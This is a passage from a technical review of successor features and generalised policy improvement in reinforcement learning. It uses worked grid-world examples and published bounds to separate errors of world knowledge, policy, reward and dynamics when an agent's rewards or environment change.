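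In this example, a corridor leads to a fork, and the fork leads to room A or room B. A run ends when the agent enters either room. The two features mark arrival in A and in B, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. During training, A gives a reward of 10 and B gives none, so the agent learns to go to A. It also tries the turn to B often enough to learn where it leads. The reward of 10 then moves to B, and the agent learns the new weights, w = (0, 10), exactly.

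Nothing else has changed, and the agent knows every transition. But its ψ in the corridor is still (0.81, 0), because A was two steps away and the agent always went there. The optimal policy now has ψ = (0, 0.81). The agent's predictions are as follows:

| Place and action | Agent's ψ | Predicted value | Best achievable value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor, walk on | (0.81, 0) | 0 | 8.1 |
| Fork, turn to A | (0.9, 0) | 0 | 0 |
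| Fork, turn to B | (0, 0.9) | 9 | 9 |

The value error in the corridor, measured against the optimal policy, is 0 − 8.1 = −8.1. The weights are right, so the reward and product terms are both zero, and the occupancy term, (0.81, −0.81) · (0, 10) = −8.1, accounts for the whole error. The order of correction changed the signs in the hand calculation but makes no difference here.

At the fork, the agent still picks B. Its forecast for that turn doesn't depend on later choices, because the run ends when the agent arrives. In the corridor, the forecast depends on which way the agent will turn at the fork, and it is still based on the old turn. The agent therefore predicts zero reward from a walk that would earn it 8.1.

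If the agent walks on and continues to learn, the error soon disappears. It now prefers B at the fork, so the temporal-difference update carries the forecast for B back to the corridor. But the error can persist if the corridor also has a side door to a room with a reward of 1. When the reward in A was 10, the agent preferred walking on to taking the door. Now it predicts 0.9 from the door and, relying on its old forecast, 0 from walking on. Unless it explores, it takes the door and never reaches the fork, where the correction would begin.

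The side door also hides the error from an observer who compares predictions with results. The agent predicts 0.9 and receives 0.9, so its value error for its own behaviour is zero. The observer would have to compare the agent with the best policy to see that it has lost 7.2.

### A transition part and a policy part

An occupancy term of −8.1 looks like a serious mistake about the world, yet this agent has made none. To separate the two possible causes, let ψ_old be the true successor features, in the present environment, of the policy for which the agent learned its forecast. Let ψ_ref be those of the reference policy, here the optimal one. Adding and subtracting ψ_old gives

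(ψ̂ − ψ_ref) · w = (ψ̂ − ψ_old) · w + (ψ_old − ψ_ref) · w.

The first product on the right, the transition part, compares the agent's forecast with what its old policy actually leads to. The remaining product, the policy part, compares the old policy with the reference policy and does not involve the agent's beliefs. In the corridor, the agent's forecast for the old policy is exactly right, so the transition part is 0 and the policy part is −8.1.

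An error can have both parts at once. Suppose the floor at the fork is slippery, so that one in ten attempted turns to A ends in B, while turns to B always succeed. If the agent never learned this, its ψ̂ is still (0.81, 0), but the old policy's true ψ is (0.729, 0.081). The transition part is (0.081, −0.081) · (0, 10) = −0.81, and the policy part is (0.729, −0.729) · (0, 10) = −7.29. The total is still −8.1, but a tenth of it now comes from a false belief about the building.

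To measure the two parts, an observer has to know the old policy, run it in the environment and count the features that occur. The agent in Barreto and colleagues' experiments keeps the weights with which it learned each ψᵢ, and they note that these are enough to recover the policy. If an agent overwrites its old weights, the observer would need a record of its earlier behaviour. Even then, the transition part includes more than false beliefs about single transitions, since a forecast can also be wrong because learning stopped too early or the features were too coarse.

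The policy part contains traces of the old objective. Suppose two agents trained in the same building and know every transition, but the first learned when A gave a reward of 10 and the second when B did. Both now have the correct weights for a reward in B, yet in the corridor the first predicts 0 and the second predicts 8.1. Their predictions differ only because they were rewarded for different things in the past. The first agent stores a zero for B because it chose not to go there under its old weights.

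The traces don't fully determine the old weights, though. Old weights of (10, 0) and (6, 5) both make A the better room, so both produce ψ = (0.81, 0). An observer can infer from this forecast that the agent once valued A at least as highly as B, but not the size of the difference.

The policy part therefore arises because the agent has yet to work out which policy now best serves its objective, given what it knows. It is separate from errors in world knowledge and in the present objective. The same is true in policy revaluation, which experimenters have also tested with people.

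### When no stored policy suits the new reward

Defenders of successor features can reply that the corridor agent failed because it had only one forecast. With a second stored policy that turns to B, GPI would compare 0 with 8.1 in the corridor, and the agent would walk on past the side door. This would remove the policy part without any new learning. In the grid of Lehnert and colleagues, storing one policy for each corner would likewise help whenever the goal returned to a corner the agent had already learned.

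The reply works as long as the library contains a policy that reaches the new reward. *Preemptive Solving of Future Problems* (2025) similarly describes GPI over training tasks as checking whether any training policy leads to the features that the new goal requires. Suppose the corridor agent's second stored policy goes through the side door instead, and would turn to A if it reached the fork. With an extra feature for the door, the new weights for A, B and the door are (0, 10, 1). Neither policy goes to B, so in the corridor GPI computes a value of 0 for walking on and 0.9 for the door, and it chooses the door.

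The theorem about the library still holds, since 0.9 is as much as either stored policy earns from the corridor. *Full-Gradient Successor Feature Learning for Multi-Task Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states the guarantee in the same relative form. GPI can depart from every stored policy at its next step, which is why it would pick B at the fork. But it evaluates that step as if a stored policy will choose all the later ones. It therefore does not account for a reward that requires a new choice further on until the agent reaches the place where that choice arises.

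The transfer bound is too loose to be useful in this case. If the two policies were learned for the weights (10, 0, 1) and (0, 0, 1), the second set of weights is nearer to the new weights, at a distance of 10. Each feature vector has a length of at most 1, so with γ = 0.9 the bound allows a loss of 2/0.1 × 10 = 200. The actual loss is 7.2, and no run in this building can earn more than 10. The bound would drop below 10 only if the agent had stored a policy for weights within 0.5 of the new ones.

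More policies would cover more rewards, but the number of policies grows very quickly with the size of the grid. A 10 by 10 grid with four actions in each cell has 4¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁶⁰, deterministic policies. Most of them are useless, so the practical problem is to choose a small set that covers many rewards. *Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features* (2022) and *Constructing an Optimal Behavior Basis for the Option Keyboard* (2025) both address this problem.

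*Successor Feature Sets* (2021) takes the opposite approach and represents the outcomes of all policies together. In the corridor without the side door, the set contains (0.81, 0), (0, 0.81) and every mixture that an agent could produce by turning at random. For any new weights, the agent can look up the best point in the set. With weights (0, 10), that point is (0, 0.81), which has a value of 8.1. The set depends only on the building, so it contains no trace of an old objective. An agent with this set no longer relies on a forecast for one policy, but it has to compute and store a much larger object.

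Another option is to make the policy an input to the forecast. Universal successor features do this with a network that takes a description of a task and returns the successor features of a policy suited to it. According to *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?* (2022), the resulting policy is optimal for every reward that is a weighted sum of the features. This guarantee holds if the network has learned the successor features correctly for the whole family of policies. For weights unlike any in training, the network has to extrapolate.

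Suppose the network receives the weights for B but wrongly returns the forecast for A, (0.81, 0). Its output is supposed to describe the policy that goes to B, which is also the reference policy, so the policy part is zero by definition and the whole −8.1 moves into the transition part. The agent may still know every transition in the building. For agents of this kind, a large transition part may mean only that the network never learned the forecast for that policy.

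An agent that has no suitable policy has to construct one. *Preemptive Solving of Future Problems* describes a way to do this with data collected on the training tasks, by computing the learning updates for the new goal's weights. The corridor agent could use its memories of both turns at the fork to learn a forecast for B without walking there again. But it can begin only once it knows or guesses the new weights. It also needs a memory of every step on the way, so it couldn't learn to reach a part of the building that it never explored.

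Lehnert and Littman propose to carry over knowledge of which states can be treated alike instead. Their representation groups states so that the groups still predict the rewards that follow any sequence of actions, so it does not depend on one policy. In one test, they compressed a grid of 100 cells into 50 groups and reused the groups on a second grid. When the groups were formed by merging neighbouring cells, the agent found a good route quickly. Merging cells of similar value put distant corners in the same group. Those corners needed different actions on the second grid, so the agent could not complete the task within 5,000 steps. Even with the better groups, the agent had to learn the new rewards and the transitions between groups, and then compute a new policy from them.

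## Four Rooms with every error term computed

The first bounds for GPI use a single number, ε, for errors in both the stored forecasts and the fitted weights. Di Ventura, Kleuker and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, separate the sources of loss and compute each one in a small grid world. In zero-shot reinforcement learning, an agent explores before it knows its task, then receives a reward function and has to act well on it without further training or planning.

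### Three sources of loss

For an agent with successor features and GPI, the bound of Di Ventura and colleagues has the form

Q*(s, a) − Q^π(s, a) ≤ 2/(1 − γ) × φ_max minᵢ ‖w_r − wᵢ‖ + 2/(1 − γ) × max |r − φ · w_r| + C maxᵢ ‖ψᵢ − ψ̂ᵢ‖.

As in the earlier transfer bound, Q* is the action-value function of the best policy, and Q^π is that of the agent's policy. The true reward is r, and the agent fits the weights w_r to r by least squares. Stored policy i is optimal for the weights wᵢ, and C is a constant that depends on w_r.

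The inference error is the distance ‖w_r − wᵢ‖ from the new weights to the nearest stored ones. It arises because a GPI agent searches only the policies in its library.

The reward error is the largest gap between the true reward and the closest weighted sum of the features. Suppose one cell of a grid gives a reward of 1, but the features record only which 4-by-4 block of cells the agent is in. Least squares gives the block a weight of 1/16. The predicted reward is 15/16 too low in the goal cell and 1/16 too high in the block's other fifteen cells.

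The approximation error is the largest difference between a learned forecast ψ̂ᵢ and the true successor features of the same policy. It comes from limited data or from a model too simple to represent ψ. In the corridor example it was zero because the agent's forecast for its old policy was exact.

Barreto, Borsa and colleagues had already combined three such terms in one bound in *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (2018). For GPI, inference error corresponds roughly to the policy part of the value error in the earlier examples, approximation error to the transition part and reward error to the reward term. But Di Ventura and colleagues give their agents the true reward function, so a reward error in their experiment can come only from coarse features, not from a learned preference for green tiles.

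### Policies indexed by rewards

Two other methods need no library because they use the reward itself to select a policy. One is universal successor features. *Universal Successor Features Approximators* (Borsa, Barreto and colleagues, 2018) describes a network ψ̂(s, a, w) that takes the task's reward weights w as an input. Every set of weights has an optimal policy, so w also serves as a label for that policy. Given a new reward with weights w_r, the agent chooses the action with the largest ψ̂(s, a, w_r) · w_r. The w_r inside ψ̂ selects the policy to forecast, and the dot product with w_r turns the forecast into a value.

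The agent always queries the policy for the new weights, so the distance term in the GPI bound is zero. This leaves only a reward error and an approximation error in the bound for universal successor features.

Forward-backward representations are based on the successor measure, which extends the successor representation to spaces with infinitely many states. The measure M^π(s, a, X) is the expected discounted time that an agent spends in a region X if it takes action a in state s and then follows policy π. *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards* (Touati and Ollivier, 2021) approximates this measure with the dot product of two learned d-dimensional vectors, F, which describes the future of a state, and B, which describes how a state can be reached. For a policy with label z, F(s, a, z) · B(s⁺) approximates the expected discounted time in s⁺, divided by how often s⁺ occurs in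 the training data.

When a reward arrives, the agent computes the label z_r = E[r(s) B(s)], an average over the training data. Multiplying the expected time in each state by its reward and adding up then gives

Q(s, a) = F(s, a, z_r) · z_r.

Each policy in the family takes the action with the largest F(s, a, z) · z. If the product matches the successor measure exactly, then for every reward r, the policy with label z_r always takes the best action according to its own values, so it is optimal.

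Touati and Ollivier prove that an exact match is possible if d is at least the number of state-action pairs. With a smaller d, even the best F and B leave a gap, which Di Ventura and colleagues count as inference error. Any further difference between the best pair and the learned pair counts as approximation error. The method has no reward error because it doesn't assume that the reward is a weighted sum of given features.

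### The experiment

Four Rooms is a standard grid world in which doorways connect four rooms. Di Ventura and colleagues use a version with 104 states, four actions, no randomness and a discount factor of 0.95. The grid is small enough that they could find the optimal policies and the true successor features and measures by solving linear equations, then compare everything the agents learned with the correct answer.

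The basic features record which square block of the grid the agent occupies. Blocks of 4 by 4 cells give 9 features, blocks of 2 by 2 give 36, and single cells give 104. Each test reward is a bell-shaped bump around a goal. The experimenters ran 50 random seeds and varied the block size, the number of training tasks and the number of recorded transitions. They caution that each of these three settings affects several error terms, so varying one setting does not completely isolate any one term.

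The GPI agent fits a separate table of successor features for each stored policy. Its approximation error therefore depends only on how much of the grid the recorded transitions cover. The other two agents need a rule for how the forecast changes with the task. For universal successor features, the rule is

ψ̂(s, a, w) = Θ₀(s, a) + Σᵢ exp(−‖w − wᵢ‖²/2σ²) Θᵢ(s, a),

where Θ₀ is a baseline forecast and each Θᵢ is a correction for training task i. A correction has its full effect at the weights of its own task and fades with distance. The forward-backward agent uses the same kind of rule for F, while the experimenters compute B directly from the successor measures of the training policies.

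Di Ventura and colleagues measured approximation error by its effect on value, (ψ − ψ̂) · w_r, rather than by the difference between the two lists of counts. A grid usually has several shortest routes to a goal, and these can pass through different blocks, so optimal policies can have different successor features but the same values. If a learned forecast described one route and the experimenters had picked another as the reference, comparing the counts would show an error where there was none.

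The errors changed as follows when the representation grew:

| Error | GPI with a fixed library | Universal successor features | Forward-backward representation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference | rises | none | falls |
| Reward | falls to zero | falls to zero | none |
| Approximation | much smaller than in the other two | rises | rises |

The total was similar across the methods, and Di Ventura and colleagues conclude that there is "no free lunch". For GPI, a finer representation can replace one error with another. Suppose the agent has one stored policy, learned for a reward of 1 in a single cell, and the reward moves to another cell in the same 4-by-4 block. With block features, the old and new weights are both 1/16 for that block, so the inference error is zero and the reward error is 15/16. With one feature per cell, the reward error disappears, but the old and new weights are √2 apart.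 The factor 2/(1 − γ) is 40, so the bound rises from 37.5, all reward error, to 56.6, all inference error.

The methods have comparable totals in this grid but may not perform equally well elsewhere. In the larger tests reported in *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?*, forward-backward representations did best overall. The results for successor features depended heavily on how the experimenters built the basic features, and only one type worked reliably.

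### One change of reward under two names

The most important result for separating errors of knowledge from errors of objective concerns rewards unlike those in training. Di Ventura and colleagues fixed the number of training tasks at four, used 36 features and sorted the 50 runs by the distance from the test task to the nearest training task. With GPI, that distance is the inference error. Universal successor features and forward-backward representations have no such term for an unfamiliar task, and their approximation error reflects the distance instead.

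This happens because the interpolation rule makes every correction close to zero far from all the training tasks, so the agent falls back on the baseline forecast Θ₀ whatever the reward is. A neural network would extrapolate differently, and its error might be larger or smaller. It would still be an approximation error, because the forecast would be for the right policy but inaccurate.

The corridor with a side door is a numerical example of the same result. The weights for room A, room B and the door again change from (10, 0, 1) to (0, 10, 1). An agent that uses GPI with only the old policy for A takes the side door, and so does an agent whose network returns the forecast for A when it should return the one for B.

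| | GPI | Universal successor features |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between the policy's weights and the new weights | 14.1 | 0 |
| Error in that policy's predicted value for walking on | 0 | 8.1 |
| Value lost in the corridor | 7.2 | 7.2 |

Only one of the two agents has approximation error, but both may know where every door leads, so this error alone does not show that an agent is ignorant of the building.

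Borsa and colleagues show that the label can change even within one network. Their agent moved through a simulated room and collected televisions, balls, hats and balloons. It trained on four tasks, each rewarding one type of object, and then faced new combinations, some with negative rewards. For each new combination, the experimenters could use the network to produce the policies of the training tasks and combine them by GPI, or to produce the policy of the new task directly. The direct method reduces the distance to zero but may increase the approximation error, since the network has to predict a policy it may never have learned.

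In this room, GPI over the training policies worked better than asking the network directly for the new task's policy. Adding that policy to GPI sometimes made the results worse, especially with negative rewards. Borsa and colleagues think errors in the forecast for that policy are a likely cause. When they trained the network on a wider range of policies, asking directly did almost as well as GPI. The same unfamiliar reward can therefore produce either kind of error in one trained network, depending on which policies the experimenter requests.

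Di Ventura and colleagues would also classify lost detail in the reward as a reward error in an agent with block features, but as an inference error in a forward-backward agent. Touati and Ollivier note that a forward-backward agent treats any reward uncorrelated with B as zero, so the label z_r and all the predicted values for that reward are zero. In their four-room maze, an agent with d = 25 often stopped right next to its goal, because a small representation blurs the reward over neighbouring cells. Block features blur the reward in a similar way.

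The dependence on design is even clearer in a later variant. *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* (2026) trains F and B only for the policy that collected the data, so the forecast takes no task label and a new reward can't make it less accurate. Di Ventura and colleagues point out that the agent takes only one step of policy improvement, which doesn't guarantee an optimal result. Any loss from an unfamiliar reward would then come from stopping after this single step, rather than from approximation error as in the original method.

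### Why a bound does not give shares

For several reasons, the bounds don't support dividing each term by the total and reporting, say, that 60 per cent of an agent's failure was inference error.

The bounds limit the reward an agent loses by acting on its estimates, which differs from the error in the estimates. If every forecast is twice what it should be, every predicted value is also doubled, but the agent still ranks the actions correctly and loses no reward. The bounds would still contain a large approximation error for this agent.

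The terms are also absolute values, so they cannot cancel. For the household robot, whose exact split was +4 and −6, they would add up to 10 instead of −2. Each term takes the worst case over all states and actions, and these worst cases may lie in different rooms, in which case the total doesn't describe any single state.

The total can exceed the most the agent could lose, as the transfer bound can in the corridor. With rewards between 0 and 1, no policy in Four Rooms can earn more than 20, and both bounds for the goal that moved within its block are higher than that.

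The relative size of the terms also depends on constants. In their full statement of the GPI bound, Di Ventura and colleagues set C to ‖w_r‖, following Borsa and colleagues. That is too small, as the corridor without the side door shows. Let the reward be 10 in B, and let the agent store the policy that goes there, so the inference and reward errors are zero. Suppose that at the fork it forecasts (0.9, 0.46) for turning to A and (0, 0.44) for turning to B, when the true counts are (0.9, 0) and (0, 0.9). The largest error is 0.46 and the weights have length 10, so the printed bound on the loss is 4.6. But the agent predicts 4.6 from A and 4.4 from B, so it turns to A and gets no reward, a loss of 8.1 measured from the corridor.

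The 2018 bound of Barreto and colleagues avoids the problem by also multiplying the approximation error by 2/(1 − γ), which raises the limit in the corridor from 4.6 to 92. In Four Rooms, the factor is 40, so a total with the printed constant would give approximation error far too little weight compared with the other terms. The bound keeps its general form with a larger C, and the finding about where an unfamiliar reward appears still holds, but a ranking of the terms by size is less certain.

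The total in the same 2018 bound reveals little about the cause of an error. Suppose the reward moves from A to B in the corridor with the side door. One agent keeps its old weights and walks to A. Its reward error is 10, the largest difference between the old and new rewards, and its inference error is zero. Another agent learns the new weights but still has only the old policy, so it takes the side door. Its reward error is zero and its inference error is 10. Both agents get the same bound, 2/(1 − 0.9) × 10 = 200. The analyst can tell the agent with the wrong objective from the one with an outdated policy by checking which term is nonzero, but only because the analyst already knows which weights each agent uses.

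Sun and colleagues give a bound whose only error term is the error in the successor features, multiplied by 3/(1 − γ) and the size of the task vector. The bound shows that such errors can limit performance, but it would have the same form if the fault in their simulated walker lay elsewhere. Their evidence that the fault lies in the successor features comes from their measurements.

Four Rooms would allow a more direct test. Di Ventura and colleagues also recorded the fraction of the optimal value that each agent gave up. Since they know the true successor features, they could replace a learned forecast with the correct one, run the agent again and see how much of the lost value the agent recovers. They could also substitute the exact reward or a larger library of policies. Each replacement would produce an actual change in performance, which could be negative. As in the hand calculation,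 these changes would depend on the order of the replacements.

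## A grid world in which rewards and dynamics both change

In the corridor and in Four Rooms, the reward moved but the dynamics stayed the same. Successor features are specific to one set of dynamics as well as one policy, so a change such as a wet floor can make every forecast in an agent's library wrong. Nikulski and colleagues extend successor features to handle such changes by giving the dynamics their own weights. They test the method on a small grid in which both the penalty for each step and the chance of slipping vary.

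### Weights for the dynamics

Successor features already treat reward as a weighted sum of features, φ · w. Nikulski and colleagues write the transition probabilities in the same way:

P(s′|s, a) = d(s, a, s′) · p,

where d is a list of dynamics features and p is a list of non-negative weights that add up to 1. On a slippery floor, for example, one dynamics feature could mark a successful step and the other a slip. The weights p = (0.9, 0.1) then describe a floor on which one step in ten goes wrong.

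For each state and action, the agent learns a table τ with a row for each dynamics feature and a column for each reward feature. A row holds the discounted feature counts that follow if the first transition is of that kind. The action value is

Q(s, a) = p · τ(s, a) · w.

Each table describes the optimal policy for one reference task, which has its own reward weights z and dynamics weights q.

Suppose the household robot goes from the hall to the corridor and then to the dock. Each step succeeds with probability 0.9. Otherwise the robot slides into the laundry room, where the run ends. The reward features mark arrival in the dock and in the laundry room, and the second step has a discount of 0.9. The table for the hall is:

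| First step | Dock | Laundry room |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds | 0.81 | 0.09 |
| Slips | 0 | 1 |

With reward weights w = (10, 0), the rows are worth 8.1 and 0, so the value of the hall is 0.9 × 8.1 = 7.29, which is correct. Waxing the floor then makes half of all steps slip, so p becomes (0.5, 0.5). The formula now gives 0.5 × 8.1 = 4.05, but the true value is 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 10 = 2.25. The new p corrects the first step, but the 0.81 in the top row still includes the old success rate for the second. Ordinary successor features have no separate term for p, so they would still predict 7.29.

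The formula adds the immediate reward under the new dynamics to the discounted value of the next state under the old dynamics, so it is exact only for the first transition. No single table could be exact for every floor, because the hall's true value depends on the square of the success rate, while p · τ · w is linear in p.

The agent can avoid this error by using the table whose q equals the new p, much as universal successor features use the new reward weights. The dynamics mismatch then disappears from the formula, and any mistake the network makes about an unfamiliar floor counts as approximation error.

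### Four sources of loss

For an agent that uses GPI with a library of reference tasks, Nikulski and colleagues prove that

Q*(s, a) − Q^π(s, a) ≤ 2/(1 − γ) × [ φ_max min (‖w − z‖ + κ‖z‖/(1 − γ)) + γ φ_max ‖w‖ max κ/(1 − γ)² + ‖w‖ρ ].

The minimum and the maximum run over the tasks in the library. The number κ is an upper bound on the sum, over all next states, of the absolute difference between the next-state probabilities under the new dynamics and under a reference task's dynamics. It lies between 0 and 2. The number ρ is the largest error in the learned tables.

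| Term inside the bracket | Expression for one reference task |
|---|---|
| Reward mismatch | φ_max ‖w − z‖ |
| Dynamics mismatch | φ_max κ‖z‖/(1 − γ) |
| Cross-dynamics error | γ φ_max κ‖w‖/(1 − γ)² |
| Approximation error | ‖w‖ρ |

The dynamics mismatch arises because a policy that was best on the old floor may be poor on the new one. No value in the reference task can exceed φ_max‖z‖/(1 − γ), so moving some probability from one next state to another can lower the expected value by only a limited amount per step. One reference task with similar rewards and dynamics is enough to keep the first two terms small.

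The cross-dynamics error comes from the steps after the first, as in the robot's prediction of 4.05 instead of 2.25. It stays small only if every task in the library has similar dynamics, since GPI may act on the prediction from any of them. If all the dynamics are identical, κ is zero and only the reward mismatch and the approximation error remain.

Both dynamics terms multiply a difference in dynamics by the size of a set of reward weights, so the effect of wrong dynamics depends on the objective. Doubling all the rewards doubles both terms, even though the floor is no more slippery. Both terms can be nonzero even when the objective is correct, unlike the product term in the signed split of a value error.

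The robot on the waxed floor shows the same dependence in an actual error. Its estimated counts are (0.405, 0.545) and the true ones are (0.225, 0.725), so the error in the counts is (0.18, −0.18). The effect on value varies with the reward weights:

| Weights for dock and laundry room | Value error |
|---|---|
| (10, 0) | 1.8 |
| (10, −10) | 3.6 |
| (10, 10) | 0 |

The robot is equally wrong about the floor in all three rows, but the resulting error depends on the weights w. The bound captures only part of this dependence, because it uses the length of w and ignores its direction. The length is 14.1 in both of the last two rows, although the errors are 3.6 and 0. The bound is also very loose, like the earlier ones. For weights of (10, 0), the cross-dynamics expression alone is about 1,018, while the error it limits is 1.8.

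*A New Representation of Successor Features for Transfer across Dissimilar Environments* (Abdolshah, Le and colleagues, 2021) gives a bound for successor features and GPI when rewards and dynamics both change, although Nikulski and colleagues later wrote that they knew of no earlier guarantee for this case. The bound's dynamics term multiplies the difference in transition probabilities by differences between the action values in the two environments.

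The older bound, as printed, can fail because it compares transition probabilities only at the state and action being evaluated. Suppose two buildings have the same rewards and the same corridor, but the rooms behind the two doors at the fork are swapped. Walking down the corridor leads to the fork in both buildings, so the printed bound on the loss is zero there. But a robot that uses one building's policy in the other takes the wrong door. The newer bound avoids this because κ covers all states and actions.

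### Training and testing on the grid

Nikulski and colleagues use a grid with three rows and four columns, with one blocked cell. The agent starts in the bottom-left corner. The run ends when it reaches either of two cells at the upper right, one with a reward of +1 and the other with −1. Every step has a small negative reward. A move goes in the intended direction with a fixed probability, here called the success rate, and otherwise goes to one side or the other with equal probability.

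The best route depends on how often moves fail and how large the penalty is for each step. If moves rarely fail, the agent should take the shortest path, even if it passes right beside the losing cell. If moves often fail, a longer and safer route is better. If each step carries a very large penalty, the agent should end the run as soon as possible, even by entering the losing cell.

The experimenters compared four models. They trained the full model and a baseline with universal successor features on the same four environments, which paired each success rate (0.65 or 0.95) with each step reward (−0.02 or −0.2). A reward-only version of the full model trained at both step rewards but only at a success rate of 0.8. A dynamics-only version trained at both success rates but only at a step reward of −0.1. Training lasted 20,000 interactions.

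The test covered all 620 combinations of success rates from 0.65 to 0.95 and step rewards from −0.20 to −0.01, both in steps of 0.01. A few of these environments also appeared in training. Value error is the average absolute difference between the predicted and optimal action values, and the reported value errors are averages over five runs. Policy accuracy is the share of states in which the model chooses the optimal action.

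| Model | Mean value error | Policy accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.063 | 93.6% |
| Universal successor features | 0.131 | 86.7% |
| Reward-only training | 0.186 | 86.8% |
| Dynamics-only training | 0.263 | 91.3% |

The value errors depended on what each model's training had left out. The reward-only model was accurate near a success rate of 0.8 and less accurate on either side. The dynamics-only model was accurate near a step reward of −0.1, at every success rate. The universal successor features were trained at success rates of 0.65 and 0.95 but were most accurate slightly below 0.8, close to the average of the two. Without an input for the dynamics, the network seems to have learned predictions for a success rate between the two used in training.

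*Zero-Shot Adaptation of Behavioral Foundation Models to Unseen Dynamics* (Bobrin, Zisman et al., 2025) describes the same averaging in forward-backward representations. An agent that learned the right way to the goal when trained on any single layout of doors learned a policy that was poor in every layout when trained on a mixture of them, because it averaged the possible futures. The paper's remedy is a network that infers the current dynamics from a short record of movements, without rewards. This method achieved up to twice the return of the baselines. An agent that averages may have seen every door in every layout and lack only a way to tell which layout it is in, but the resulting error would still be counted in the occupancy term.

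### Worse values, better choices

The dynamics-only model has the largest value error of the four, but only the full model produces better policies. Nikulski and colleagues explain that a wrong value does not necessarily change which action has the highest value.

A simplified choice between two routes to the winning cell shows how this can happen. The short route takes five steps, and a slip to one side on the last step ends the run in the losing cell. The long route takes seven steps and is safe. Each step carries a penalty of 0.05, the success rate is 0.95, and there is no discounting. One model overestimates the step penalty as 0.1, and another underestimates the success rate as 0.8.

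| | Short route | Long route | Mean value error |
|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 0.70 | 0.65 | – |
| Model with the wrong step cost | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Model with the wrong success rate | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.075 |

The model with the wrong step cost has four times the value error of the model with the wrong success rate, but it still takes the better route because its mistake lowers the values of both routes. The wrong success rate lowers only the short route's value, which is enough to reverse the choice. Something similar probably happened in the grid, where every route includes the step cost but only some routes pass the losing cell.

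The action gap is the difference in value between the best action and an alternative. *Classification-based Approximate Policy Iteration* (2014) points out that if small gaps are rare, value estimates can be inaccurate in much of the state space without changing the policy. According to *Taming the Noise in Reinforcement Learning via Soft Updates* (2015), errors do the most harm when they are about as large as the gap. The best action usually still looks best when the gap is much larger than the error, and choosing the wrong action loses little value when the gap is much smaller.

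Large value errors can still be dangerous. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) restates Singh and Yee's 1994 result that an agent acting on wrong values loses at most 2γ/(1 − γ) times its largest value error. With γ = 0.99, the factor is 198. This is only an upper bound on the loss, so it cannot be used to predict which of two models will choose better.

Ranking components by value error can therefore mislead an engineer who wants to improve behaviour. In the grid, leaving out variation in rewards during training led to larger value errors than leaving out variation in dynamics, but leaving out variation in dynamics hurt policy accuracy more.

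A better measure for this purpose is the error in the difference between two action values. This error also splits into occupancy and reward terms, with ψ(s, a) − ψ(s, b) in place of ψ(s). In the example, the short route is truly better by 0.05. With the wrong step cost, it appears better by 0.15, an error of +0.10. With the wrong success rate, it appears worse by 0.10, an error of −0.15. By this measure, the model with the wrong success rate has the larger error, and it is also the model that leads to the worse route.

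Policy accuracy counts a mistake between two actions of nearly equal value as heavily as a step into the losing cell, so a policy with 91.3 per cent accuracy does not necessarily earn more reward than one with 86.8 per cent. The difference between these two accuracies, 4.5 percentage points, is also smaller than their standard deviations of 11.3 and 12.6 points.

### What the experiment leaves open

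During the test, the experimenters gave all the models the true weights w and all but the universal successor features the true p. As with the simulated arm, the reward term is therefore zero and the errors are in the forecasts. This holds even for the dynamics-only model, which performs poorly when rewards are unfamiliar. The grid experiment compares two gaps in training rather than an error of knowledge with an error of objective.

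The learning rule may explain why unfamiliar rewards disturb the forecast. It corrects the total value p · τ · w, not the separate entries of τ. If an agent has only trained with the reward weights (10, 5), a value of 5 could mean half a visit to the first feature or one visit to the second. Both forecasts fit the training data perfectly, but if the weights change to (10, 0), the first gives a value of 5 and the second gives 0. Nikulski and colleagues say they are working on a rule that corrects the entries separately.

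Their rule also differs from the theorem's definition of τ because it applies the training task's p, rather than q, to the forecast for the next state. The theorem therefore covers the trained network only if the approximation error includes this difference.

The two restricted models trained on two environments and the full model on four, so part of their disadvantage may come from training on fewer environments. The universal successor features trained on all four but never received p. Nikulski and colleagues attribute the full model's lead over this baseline to the separation of rewards and dynamics. Testing an ordinary network with p as an extra input would show whether the separation matters or only the additional information.

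A further test measured the agents' returns over the first 50 steps when they had to estimate the unknown weights themselves. The full model adapted quickly in all the test environments, while the universal successor features adapted only in some. The supplied weights are therefore less of a concern, but the agents still received the features for both rewards and dynamics. Such features are easy to write down for a world with twelve cells, but a robot with a camera would have to learn them or have someone design them.

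### Dynamics that keep changing

Earlier work by Abdolshah and colleagues adapted old forecasts without describing the dynamics explicitly. They treat successor features from old environments as noisy measurements of those in a new one, and combine the two with Gaussian processes, a statistical method that interpolates between observations and estimates the uncertainty of the result. The less alike the environments are, the higher the assumed noise should be, and the less weight the old forecasts receive.

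After 1,000 observations in the new environment, this method did better than fine-tuning the old forecasts or fitting a linear map from old to new. One test required the agent to balance a pole on a cart after the pole's length had changed from 0.5 to 3 metres, which changes the dynamics. Another used mazes with obstacles in different places. The agent could pass through the obstacles for a penalty of 50, so moving them changed the rewards but not which moves were possible.

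*Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features* (Chua, Precup and Richards, 2026) studies dynamics that drift throughout training. In a three-dimensional version of Four Rooms, the environment replaced the agent's chosen action with another, with a probability that rose and fell between 0 and 0.45. The agent saw only camera images. It earned +1 at a green box and −1 at a yellow one, and the experimenters reversed these rewards from time to time. In other experiments, simulated bodies learned to walk or run while their mass changed every ten episodes.

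Chua and colleagues' agent keeps several copies of its successor features. The fastest copy learns from experience, and each slower copy moves gradually towards its neighbours and pulls them towards itself. The researchers compared this with the same mechanism applied to action values, a method that protects important network parameters, and methods that reset part of the network to make it learn faster. They averaged the results over five runs.

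Methods that preserved old learning did better than those that reset it. Copying the successor features worked best under strong periodic drift, but copying the action values worked better when the mass varied by only a quarter of the possible range. When the drift did not repeat regularly, successor features kept their advantage in the two simpler bodies but not in the four-legged and humanoid ones. Under random drift, the two methods performed about equally. This pattern makes sense if the slow copies help mainly when old dynamics return.

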